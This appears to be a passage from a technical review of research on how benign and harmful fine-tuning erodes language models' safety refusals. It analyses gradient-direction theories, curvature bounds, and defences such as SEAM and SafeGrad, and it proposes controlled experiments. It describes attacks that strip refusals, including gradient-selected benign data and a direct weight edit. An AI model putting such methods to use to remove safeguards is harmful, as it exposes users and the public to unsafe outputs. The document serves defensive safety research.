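They tested the shortest gradients in a separate comparison, apparently after training on four tasks in turn. The attack success rate for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was 16.6% after training on all the data, 11.8% on a random selection, 6.0% on examples with gradients near the median length and 3.0% on those with the shortest. Choosing the shortest gradients lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points in the three models they tried.

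Gradient length seems to mark a type of example, rather than cause more damage by moving the model further. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, largely removes the overall scale of the gradients, and Bach and colleagues report that clipping, which caps the length of each update, did not solve the problem. The longest gradients came mostly from classification and short factual questions, where the target answer is terse and the aligned model would have written several sentences.

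Bach and colleagues' evidence on direction is much weaker. They compared each gradient with the direction from the aligned model's weights back to those of the original pretrained model, using only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part. In the last layer of Qwen-2.5, the cosine for the value matrix was 0.119 for long gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. In the last-layer MLP of Llama-3.1, it was 0.104 and 0.102. In the middle layers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance in either model. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive cosine means a return towards the pretrained model only if they used the direction of the step rather than the gradient. These results don't directly measure the angle between harmful and benign gradients, but they offer no support for choosing a middle layer to look for dangerous directions.

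Guo and colleagues trained aligned models on benign subsets with high, low or random gradient conflict, and report that all three subsets broke the models' refusals to a similar degree. They conclude that conflict with safety is sufficient to cause the damage but not necessary.

The strength of the training may explain the disagreement with He and colleagues. In the full fine-tuning runs by Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B to 75.4%, which left little room for a ranking to make a difference. In the experiment by He and colleagues, random examples gave only 13.0%. The low-conflict group may also have conflicted somewhat with refusals, since even the lowest-ranked examples can have some conflict. Showing that the damage can occur without conflict would require examples whose gradients do not oppose refusals at all. Still, a forecast that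 works only under mild training is of limited use to a company that cannot control how customers fine-tune its models.

### The tangent-space bound on spillover

These experiments show correlations. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a condition under which training on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. They use the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss. For an input x, let J_x be the table of slopes of every output with respect to every parameter. The slopes at the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions, called the tangent space, and gradient descent starts out moving inside it. The overlap κ between this space and some other population of inputs follows from

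κ² = min E[‖J_x v‖²],

where the minimum is over all directions v of length 1 in the tangent space and the average is over the other inputs. If κ is large, no direction available to fine-tuning leaves those inputs alone.

For example, in a linear model with a single output, θ · x, the gradient of the output with respect to θ is x. To raise the output by 5 on the input (3, 4), gradient descent moves the parameters by (0.6, 0.8), the shortest step that works. This raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.6 and on (0, 1) by 0.8, and leaves the output on (4, −3) unchanged. If the other population consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers, κ² is (0.36 + 0.64)/2, or 0.5.

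For non-linear models trained with squared error, the theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared change in the outputs:

½ E[‖f_after(x) − f_before(x)‖²] ≥ c (κ ‖r‖ / σ)².

Here r contains the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the largest stretching factor of their combined slope table, and c is a constant. To correct errors of size ‖r‖, the parameters must move by at least about ‖r‖/σ, and any movement within the tangent space changes the other outputs by at least κ times its length. The rest of the proof shows that, if the errors are small enough, the slopes change too little during training to invalidate these two bounds.

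A penalty on moving the weights therefore may not help, because learning the new answers still requires moving them in those directions. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this in small synthetic models with 80-dimensional inputs, including one with an attention layer. Spillover grew with the overlap, and a penalty that reduced weight movement did not eliminate it. They also found more spillover on inputs further from the training examples, but this is partly automatic, since doubling an input to a linear model doubles the change in its output.

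The theorem is a useful argument that narrow training can have wide effects, but it does not predict a loss of safety. It bounds the size of the change but not its direction, so benign training that makes refusals more likely could also satisfy it. The loss gradient is J_xᵀe, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and only e determines which way a step pushes the answer. Language models also use a different loss from the one in the theorem. Because κ is the minimum over all directions, the bound weakens as the training set grows. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 100 answers of ten tokens give up to 32 million directions, and the bound is zero if even one of them has no effect on harmful requests. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study of real language models.

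### Damage from an orthogonal start

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* covers the opposite case, where the benign gradient is initially perpendicular to every direction that refusals depend on. Training then moves into those directions only because of the curvature of the benign loss.

The theory starts from the loss on refusals. It assumes that the aligned model is already optimal on them, so the average refusal gradient is zero and any small movement Δ of the parameters raises the refusal loss by about

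½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which here is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of individual refusals. The formula therefore equals half the average of (g · Δ)². Movement along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues does the most damage, and together these eigenvectors form the sensitive subspace. The theory requires three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has d large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
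- **Initial orthogonality.** The benign gradient g_ben has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** ‖F^½ P H g_ben‖ ≥ γ, where H is the Hessian of the benign loss and P projects onto the sensitive subspace.

The product H g_ben describes how the benign gradient changes as the model moves along it. To see how it enters, treat training as a smooth path with velocity −g_ben(θ), and let t be the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The acceleration is the rate at which the velocity changes, which is −H times the velocity, or H g_ben. The position after a short time is therefore

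θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g_ben + (t²/2) H g_ben + terms of order t³.

If the benign gradient has a component c in a sensitive direction, the model moves a distance ct in that direction. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so it grows as t². If the component is zero, only the curvature term moves the model into the sensitive subspace. The distance then grows as t² and the damage as t⁴, with a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8.

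In a simple example, a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at zero. The refusal loss rises by 50b², so refusal is sensitive only to b, and the benign loss is −a + ab. The first benign gradient is (−1, 0), which is perpendicular to the b direction. But as a grows, the slope with respect to b becomes a, and training pushes b down. After time t, b is about −t²/2. The table compares this with a straight path that overlaps slightly with the b direction from the start, where b = 0.1t.

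| Training time t | Damage, orthogonal start | Damage, overlapping start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 under a t⁴ law and by 4 under a t² law, but early in training the t⁴ law gives less damage. An orthogonal start therefore delays the harm, and a check after the first few steps could miss it.

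The paper calls the degradation "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but its proof has a gap. The bound on the damage leaves out terms of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. Changing the refusal loss in the example to 50(b + a²/2)² keeps the same curvature at the start, so all three conditions still hold. But the path with a ≈ t and b ≈ −t²/2 now stays close to the curve where this loss is zero, and the damage at t = 0.4 is about 0.0005 instead of 0.32. An appendix adds the requirement that the coupling outweigh any rotation of the sensitive subspace, which would exclude this example but doesn't resolve the problem with the t³ terms in the proof.

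The assumption that the model is optimal is also strong. If the average refusal gradient isn't exactly zero, the refusal loss can change in proportion to t, which is faster at first than either law. The two-sided score of He and colleagues worked, and it depends on a refusal gradient that still has a meaningful direction.

### The evidence for the curvature theory

The researchers directly tested only one of the three conditions, that F has low rank. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that the eigenvalues fall off steeply. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so a low rank was guaranteed. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between 100 refusals and 100 science questions. In the model before safety training, the largest eigenvalue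 made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. The refusal gradients do seem more concentrated, though the repetitive wording of refusals may be part of the reason.

Guo and colleagues also found that safety training made the largest eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. This seems to conflict with the idea that alignment creates sharp curvature, but F consists of squared refusal gradients, which shrink as refusals become more probable. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP down matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for the science questions. Some of that rise may be a result of the damage instead of its cause. If the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.98 to 0.5, the slope for that token grows from 0.02 to 0.5 and its square grows 625-fold.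 This effect can't fully explain the changes, since the eigenvalues in the middle layers continued to fall.

To connect the geometry with actual damage, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* introduces an overlap score,

OS = ΔWᵀ F ΔW,

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix over a complete fine-tuning run, written as one long list and compressed in the same way as the gradients. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with all weights trainable. Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5.

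| Training data | Llama, full | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Mathematics, 100 random | 1.38 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.76 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Medical advice (bad) | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.92 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Financial advice (risky) | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.94 |
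| 100 harmful pairs | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the harmful pairs and the two kinds of bad advice, and much lower for summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics. But the score did not predict the damage from Alpaca Top 100, which He and colleagues had selected by gradient. Full fine-tuning on this set raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, yet its overlap score was similar to those of the benign sets. The researchers suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca may explain this.

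This is a serious failure, because Alpaca Top 100 is the best test of the puzzle that the theory addresses. Bad medical advice is not really benign data. If we set aside the medical and financial advice, the score separates openly harmful data from ordinary data but misses the ordinary-looking data that break refusals. The mathematics problems also count against the score, since they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 despite being in the low-overlap group.

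With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness in either model. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so a matrix F computed beforehand no longer describes them well. The LoRA column for Llama contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since fine-tuning on summaries and mathematics left the rating at 1.10, just below its starting value.

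Doubling the weight change quadruples the score, so a high value may only mean that training changed the weights a lot. The score also ignores signs. Because ΔWᵀFΔW is the average of (g · ΔW)² over refusals, an update that makes refusals more likely can score as high as one that makes them less likely. Computing the score also requires the weights after fine-tuning, so it cannot predict damage from the first gradients, although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk in advance. It can still save a developer from having to test the model's answers.

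### Measuring the curvature term

The paper never measures curvature coupling and calls measuring it "computationally prohibitive". The claim that damage is inevitable therefore applies only to models and datasets where someone has shown that this condition holds, and so far nobody has shown it for a language model.

The full Hessian is indeed out of reach, but the condition needs only its product with one vector. Two gradients on the same benign batch are enough to estimate that product, by the method that Wang and colleagues used to train SEAM:

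```
u      = g_ben / length(g_ben)
Hg     = length(g_ben) * (g_ben(theta + eps*u) - g_ben(theta)) / eps

first  = mean over refusals of (g_ref · g_ben)^2
second = mean over refusals of (g_ref · Hg)^2

t_cross = 2 * sqrt(first / second)
```

Here `second` estimates γ², provided that F is close enough to low-rank that leaving out the projection P makes little difference. The direct overlap contributes t² · first / 2 to the predicted damage, and the curvature contributes t⁴ · second / 8 (ignoring the interaction between them). The two are equal at `t_cross`. A run of 25 plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 5e-5 reaches t = 0.00125. If `t_cross` is 0.1, curvature has almost no influence during that run and the first gradients should be a fair guide, but they are not if `t_cross` is 0.0001. For AdamW, the vector u has to follow the optimiser's step, and t has to change accordingly.

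The t⁴ law can also be tested directly by measuring damage throughout training, since the published experiments measure it only at the end. On a log-log plot, the rise in refusal loss against t should have a slope near 4 after an orthogonal start and near 2 with direct overlap. Plotting it against the number of steps can give the wrong answer, because many training recipes raise the learning rate steadily from zero at the start. During that phase, t grows as the square of the number of steps, so t² damage would also have a slope near 4.

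### Making the forecast a fair test

A stronger test of the first gradients would fix the scores before training, then fine-tune on groups from the whole ranking, including the middle. He and colleagues compared only the top and bottom of the ranking with a random sample, which cannot show whether the damage rises steadily with the score. Each group should have the same mix of answer lengths and formats, because otherwise a high score may only indicate that an answer is a list.

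The test should also compare the gradient score with forecasts that use the same data but take less compute, such as those based on the share of list-style answers, the length of each example's gradient, or the similarity of activations. If these predict the damage as well, the angle between gradients adds nothing to the prediction. At least one training recipe should be mild enough that random benign data leave most refusals in place. The test should also record the harmful loss and the refusal loss at each step. When a forecast fails, researchers could then check whether the losses changed differently than predicted or the model's answers did not follow the losses.

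## Testing whether the geometry is a cause

A gradient score can predict damage even if gradient directions do not cause it, because something else, such as list-style answers, may produce both the score and the damage. To show that the directions make a model vulnerable, researchers have to change only the directions and see whether the outcome changes. The effect should grow with the size of the change. Researchers also need to check that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect, because almost any disturbance slows training, and a model that learns less probably also loses fewer of its refusals.

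A fair random control for removing a gradient's component along the refusal gradient subtracts a random vector of the same length as that component. Removing the gradient's component along a random direction instead would change almost nothing, because with ten million parameters the typical cosine between the gradient and a random direction is about 0.0003.

### Changing SEAM's cosine loss

Wang and colleagues trained versions of SEAM, each missing one term of the loss. Without the cosine loss, which pushes harmful and benign gradients towards opposite directions, harmful fine-tuning had little effect on the zero-shot score. Without the unlearning loss, the score still fell, but by less than with full SEAM. The version without the refusal loss scored close to chance anyway, so it is of little use for explaining the collapse.

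They also varied the weight of the cosine loss while keeping the other two terms on. The table gives the results of attacks at two learning rates.

| Weight of cosine loss | 5e-5: harmfulness | 5e-5: zero-shot | 1e-4: harmfulness | 1e-4: zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 48.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 43.1 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| 0.01 (default) | 3.1 | 42.7 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.2 |
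| 1 | 3.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 25.5 |

Under the stronger attack, raising the weight of the cosine loss from 0.0001 to 0.001 produced a useless model instead of a capable, harmful one. Together with the run that left out the cosine loss, this result is good evidence that the loss causes the collapse.

The results don't yet show a graded effect, since raising the weight another thousandfold made no difference. But the weight measures the geometry only indirectly. A weight of 0.001 may already push the cosine as low as it will go, and a model that does no better than guessing can't score much lower. Testing a few weights between 0.0001 and 0.001, and reporting the cosine each model reached, would show whether more opposition between the gradients does more damage.

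Under the weaker attack, harmfulness stayed near 3 at every weight on the cosine loss, compared with 77.5 for the undefended model. The surviving refusals therefore probably come from the unlearning and refusal losses. The smallest weight failed against the stronger attack, however. The cosine loss also lowered general ability from 48.7 to about 43 once its weight reached 0.001.

The unlearning loss stayed on throughout the sweep, so the table cannot show whether the cosine loss works alone. In a separate test of ε, the small shift used to estimate the cosine's gradient, Wang and colleagues trained models with only the cosine loss. Very small or large values of ε either damaged the model before the attack or weakened the collapse, and they chose 0.001 as the best balance. This suggests that the cosine loss can produce the collapse on its own, but they measured only zero-shot scores, so the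 test does not show how refusals changed.

Training on the cosine changes the angle between the gradients, but it may also alter their lengths or the curvature of the loss around the model. A model in a very steep region could collapse under large steps in many directions. When Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with mathematics problems as the benign data for SEAM, the stronger attack still reduced the zero-shot score to 26.3. They conclude that the choice of benign data isn't critical, but the same result would follow if the collapse didn't depend on opposing benign gradients in particular. Testing a version of SEAM that turns the harmful gradient away from a random vector would help separate the two explanations.

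### Noise and attempts to undo the opposition

In another test, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the attacker's gradients. Under the stronger attack, the zero-shot score stayed between 24.3 and 25.8 as the noise's standard deviation varied from 0 to 10, and harmfulness never exceeded 1.8. They infer that the defence works even when the attacker does not follow the harmful gradient precisely.

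That is compatible with the geometric explanation, because independent noise partly cancels over many steps. Suppose the harmful gradient has length 1 and the same direction at every step of plain gradient descent, and each step also includes independent noise of length 10. A single step then has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the harmful direction. Over 250 steps, the harmful parts add up to a length of 250, but the noise adds up to only 10 × √250, or about 158. The total movement therefore has a cosine of about 0.85 with the harmful direction.

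But the result is equally compatible with a model that breaks whenever its weights move far enough. Attacking both the SEAM model and the undefended one with only noise would distinguish between the two explanations.

An attack designed to reverse the opposition is a more direct test. The attacker adds the cosine loss with its sign flipped, which pushes the harmful and benign gradients back toward agreement while the model learns the harmful answers. If opposition causes the collapse, removing it should protect the model's abilities. Instead, the zero-shot score fell further than under the ordinary attack. It fell to 35.5 rather than 42.7 at a learning rate of 5e-5, and to 25.6 rather than 39.3 at 8e-5.

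Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of retracing SEAM's training path through a complicated loss landscape. They do not report the cosine between the gradients during the attack, which is needed to interpret the result. If the gradients came back into agreement and the model still collapsed, the result would count against the geometric explanation. If they stayed opposed, the attack never changed the geometry, so its failure is not evidence for or against that explanation.

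Attackers can also add a benign loss to the harmful one, which should offset some of the damage if the gradients are opposed. At a weight of 0.2, this raised the SEAM model's zero-shot score from 42.7 to 44.6. But it also raised the undefended model's from 50.6 to 52.9, so the benefit was not specific to SEAM.

Opposed gradients also do not protect against attacks that do not follow them. For example, the direct weight edit removed refusals from the SEAM model almost as often as from the undefended one.

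All these experiments concern damage to a model that SEAM has trained so that its harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. They do not test whether overlapping gradients in an ordinary model let benign training weaken its refusals. To test this, researchers have to change the training steps of an ordinary model.

### Removing the conflict with refusals

SafeGrad, the defence by Yi and colleagues, does change the steps. At each step, it computes the gradient g_task on the user's data and the gradient g_safe on a small set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

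g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

The result is perpendicular to g_safe. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, so the final gradient is g′ + ρ g_safe, with ρ = 1 by default.

Yi and colleagues tested it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful and the rest were film-review classification. The defences that needed safety examples had 100. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama-Guard-3-8B, an automatic classifier, flagged as unsafe, averaged over five mixtures.

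| Training method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4 | 53.1 | 45.5 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 22.8 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| SafeGrad | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model. SafeGrad works very well as a defence, but it is weaker evidence about whether the geometry is a cause, because it also trains the model to behave safely at every step.

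The two parts are hard to separate even on paper. When the dot product is negative, subtracting the conflicting component is the same as adding a positive multiple of the safety gradient. Writing a for |g_task · g_safe| / ‖g_safe‖², the final gradient is

g_task + (ρ + a) g_safe.

For example, if the task gradient is (−2, 3) and the safety gradient is (1, 0), the projection gives (0, 3), and adding the safety gradient gives (1, 3). Adding three times the safety gradient to the original task gradient gives the same result. SafeGrad is therefore ordinary training on both objectives, with extra weight on safety whenever the two gradients conflict.

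To isolate the projection's effect, researchers would need one run with the projection and ρ = 0, and another with ρ = 1 and no projection. Yi and colleagues varied ρ only from 0.5 to 100. Mixing the safety examples into the training data is not an equivalent comparison, because they make up only about a tenth of that data, whereas SafeGrad gives their gradient the same weight as the task's.

The choice of safety loss made a large difference. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 31.5% when SafeGrad used an ordinary loss on refusals and 4.6% when it used the KL divergence from the original model. Both versions removed the conflicting component, so removing it was not enough by itself.

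Their ablations also lack a control that subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part the projection removes. This control would be informative because the removed part is small. They measured cosines of −0.05 to −0.13 between the mixed-data gradient and the safety gradient, so the removed part accounts for 0.3–1.7% of the task gradient's squared length. If subtracting a random vector of that length had no effect, the direction would clearly matter. Their plot shows a cosine of zero after the projection, but it can't replace the control because the formula guarantees that value. They also trained with AdamW, so the actual step may not be perpendicular to the safety gradient.

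Safety-preserving fine-tuning, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace instead of a single gradient. For perpendicular directions u₁ to u_k, each of length 1, projecting out the whole subspace would give

g′ = g_task − (g_task · u₁)u₁ − … − (g_task · u_k)u_k.

A method that targets only conflict excludes gradient terms that do not harm refusals. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. They report that the method maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even under adversarial fine-tuning. They also prove a bound on how far safety can drift. These results support the method, but showing that the geometry causes them requires a comparison with k unrelated directions, scaled to change the gradient by the same amount.

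### Protecting weights in different coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on benign data, school mathematics, while freezing the weights with the largest refusal gradients. They did this once in the model's ordinary coordinates and once after rotating each weight matrix to match the main directions of its input activations on refusal examples. The average attack success rate, over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 20.8% without freezing, 9.2% with freezing in the ordinary coordinates and 6.9% with freezing in the rotated ones. Mathematics accuracy was 41.2% without freezing, 40.4% with freezing in the ordinary coordinates and 39.0% in the rotated ones.

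In a version of Llama-2-7B that had separate safety training, freezing more weights in the ordinary coordinates lowered the attack success rate, from 53.8% with none frozen to 34.0% with 10% frozen and 18.4% with half frozen. Freezing 10% in the rotated coordinates lowered it to 14.7%.

The rotated version shows no such gradual effect in the chat model, where freezing 1% of the coefficients gave 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. The safety-relevant part may be very concentrated, or the rotation itself may be responsible. Plain gradient descent follows the same path in rotated coordinates, but an optimiser such as AdamW does not, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Kim and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each method. The experiment lacks a control run in the rotated coordinates at the same learning rate, with nothing frozen.

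The rule ranks weights by the size of the refusal gradient and ignores its sign, so it tests whether refusals depend on certain weights, not whether benign and refusal gradients conflict.

### Forcing a gradient component to change sign

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the best controls. It studies an "evil" persona instead of refusals, and uses the gradients of activations instead of weights. For an activation h, the gradient ∂L/∂h describes how the loss would change if h changed. The gradient of a weight matrix is computed from the gradient of its output, so changing the output's gradient during training also changes the weight gradient.

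They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in a malicious style. To find the trait direction v, they subtracted the model's average activation on answers without the trait from its average on answers with it. They then measured

cos(−∂L/∂h, v),

which is positive when gradient descent would push the activation towards the trait. For the malicious data, the average was 0.0122.

One defence adds a multiple of v to the activations at layer 20 during training and removes it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Adding the vector changed the cosine from 0.0122 to −0.0214. After training, an automatic judge rated the model's malice at 33.3 out of 100, compared with 91.7 without the defence.

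A random vector of the same length also pushed the gradient away from the vector's own direction, but it did not reverse the push towards malice. After training with the random vector, the model's malice was 98% of the undefended level. With a vector for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), it was 95%. Malice fell further as the strength of the malice vector increased, from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

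This comparison has a random control and a graded effect, but the added vector changes more than the gradient along v. So in another experiment, Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and altered only the gradient, at every layer and token. They forced its component along v to point away from the trait or towards it, or removed that component. The table shows the malice ratings after one pass through the data.

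| Training data | Direction | Unchanged | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malice | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal | Malice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Changing the sign of the gradient's component along the trait direction almost completely determined whether the model became malicious, while the same change along a random direction had no effect. The random direction is a reasonably fair control. The gradient at one token typically has a small component along any direction. Along a random direction, the signs of these components vary across tokens and mostly cancel, so forcing them all to agree creates a steady push there too.

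The last column is the most relevant to gradient projection. Removing the component along v barely reduced malice, so the model could learn the trait without it. Forcing the sign does more than removal because it adds a constant push in the chosen direction. This push can create malice even from normal data, so it is sufficient to produce the trait, but the result does not show that ordinary training relies on it. Forcing the component towards the trait also cut the coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing to push in either direction beyond one pass made the model incoherent.

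Grant and colleagues treat the gradient shift as one cause among several. Removing the component while the defence was on raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2, so it accounted for only part of the protection. In a second defence, which adds prompts asking for malicious answers during training, removing the component made almost no difference (1.2 before and 1.1 after).

Before training, the gradients predicted one difference between the vectors. The malice vector reversed the push towards both malice and sycophancy, whereas the sycophancy vector reversed only the push towards sycophancy. In training, the malice vector protected against both traits, and the sycophancy vector gave little protection against malice. But a larger shift in the gradient did not generally mean a stronger defence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector shifted the gradient more than the prompts did, yet it reduced malice only to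 55.8, while the prompts reduced it to 0.9.

If refusals behave the same way, removing one conflicting direction may do little, and SafeGrad's success may come more from the safety gradient it adds. This is a guess based on results for a different trait and a different kind of gradient. Running SafeGrad with ρ = 0 would test it.

### Training without the main gradient directions

A direction may contribute nothing to learning even if it contains nearly all of the gradient. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari et al., 2018) found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly along the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. The paper suggested that learning may happen mostly within that subspace.

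Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by changing the training steps. If P projects onto the steep directions and h is the learning rate, their two variants, as *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes them, are

θ_new = θ − h P g (steep directions only)

θ_new = θ − h (g − P g) (everything else).

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first variant often failed to reduce the loss, even though it keeps nearly all of the gradient's length. The second variant continued to reduce the loss, so training made its progress outside the small subspace with which the gradient was aligned.

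A loss with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let L = 50a² + 0.5b², and start at a = 0.1 and b = 1, where the loss is 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so the steep direction a accounts for 99% of its squared length. With a step size of 0.02, a moves from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves 50a² unchanged. b moves from 1 to 0.98, so the entire decrease in loss, about 0.02, comes from the direction that accounts for 1% of the squared length.

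The first-order formula used throughout the gradient explanation predicts that the loss will fall by h‖g‖², or 2.02, which is more than the whole loss. The formula fails because the slope along direction a reverses within a single step. With a slightly larger step of 0.021, moving along a alone would raise the loss. Deng and colleagues prove that for quadratic losses whose steep and flat directions differ enough in curvature, a range of step sizes exists where steps along the steep directions raise the loss and steps along the flat ones lower it.

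If each step along a direction undoes the previous one, harmful and benign gradients could overlap strongly in that direction without any lasting effect on refusals. This may not happen when fine-tuning at a low learning rate. A simple check is to move the model along only the component the two gradients share, as far as one real step would move it, and see whether the harmful loss falls as predicted.

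Restricting training sometimes confirms that a subspace matters. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) divides the parameter space by how strongly a network's final weights depend on its initial ones. Training restricted to the largest part, called the bulk, made no progress unless the researchers allowed about 4,000 directions. Training outside the bulk worked about as well as ordinary training. The experiment by Song, Ahn and Yun used a different set of directions, the flat ones, so the results do not conflict.

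### An experiment for one model

Llama-2-7b-Chat is a good candidate for a decisive test. It is the undefended model in the SEAM figure, and fine-tuning it on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected using gradients reliably damages its safety training.

The test should change only the part of each training step that favours compliance over refusal. For a set of harmful requests with both kinds of answer, that direction is the difference between the harmful and refusal gradients. Since AdamW's steps differ from the raw gradient, the change has to apply to the optimiser's proposed step:

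```
for each training step:
    step = the optimiser's proposed change to the weights
    u    = (g_harm - g_ref) / length(g_harm - g_ref)
    s    = -(step · u)

    real test:  step = step + lambda * s * u
    control:    step = step + lambda * s * r
```

Here `s` is the amount of movement towards compliance and `r` is a control direction of length 1, so both versions change the step by the same length. At λ = 0 training is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the real test removes the whole component. Testing values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would show whether the protection grows with the size of the change. Values above 1 would amount to refusal training, and negative values would move towards harmful fine-tuning, so success in either range would prove little.

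At least two controls are necessary. The first sets `r` to a random vector. The second sets `r` to the difference between the gradients for two styles of answer to the same harmless questions, such as formal and casual, with any overlap with `u` removed. The second control is stricter because the loss probably changes very little along a random vector in a space of 6.7 billion dimensions, while the difference between gradients for real answers has an effect on the model closer to that of `u`.

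The researcher should compute the direction `u` from several hundred requests to limit noise. The real test should have two versions. In the first, the researcher computes `u` once, before training. This tests the published explanation, because the gradient plots also come from the model before fine-tuning. In the second, the researcher recomputes `u` at every step, because the gradients may change direction during training. With small steps, recomputing `u` keeps the balance between the harmful and refusal losses nearly constant on the requests used to compute it, so those losses are not evidence of success. The researcher should instead measure how the model answers new harmful requests.

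All the runs should stop at the same benign loss, not after the same number of steps, because a change that only slows learning would otherwise look like protection. The researcher should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would appear safe.

Testing four values of λ above zero in two real tests and two controls gives 16 conditions, and an unchanged baseline makes 17. Ten random seeds per condition would require 170 runs, but each could be short, since He and colleagues used only 25 steps per run. If results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 66.5%, the attack success rate He and colleagues found with these examples, to near the 13.0% they found with random ones.

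| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Damage falls steadily as λ rises with the fixed direction, but not with the controls | The model's first gradients identify a direction through which benign training weakens refusals |
| Only the recomputed direction protects the model | The direction matters but changes during training, so a plot made beforehand cannot explain the damage |
| The controls protect the model equally well | The protection comes from disturbing the training, not from the direction |
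| Nothing protects the model | The damage comes through changes that these harmful and refusal answers do not capture |

The same code can also test the SEAM figure. The researcher would remove the part of each update to the layer-12 query matrix that lies in the plotted plane of PC2 and PC3, and leave the rest of training unchanged. This will probably have no effect, because in the freezing test by Lee and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning removed this model's refusals even though layers 6 to 14, which include that matrix, were frozen. A null result would show that the plotted overlap isn't necessary for the damage in this setting, but harmful and benign gradients could still interact elsewhere in the model.
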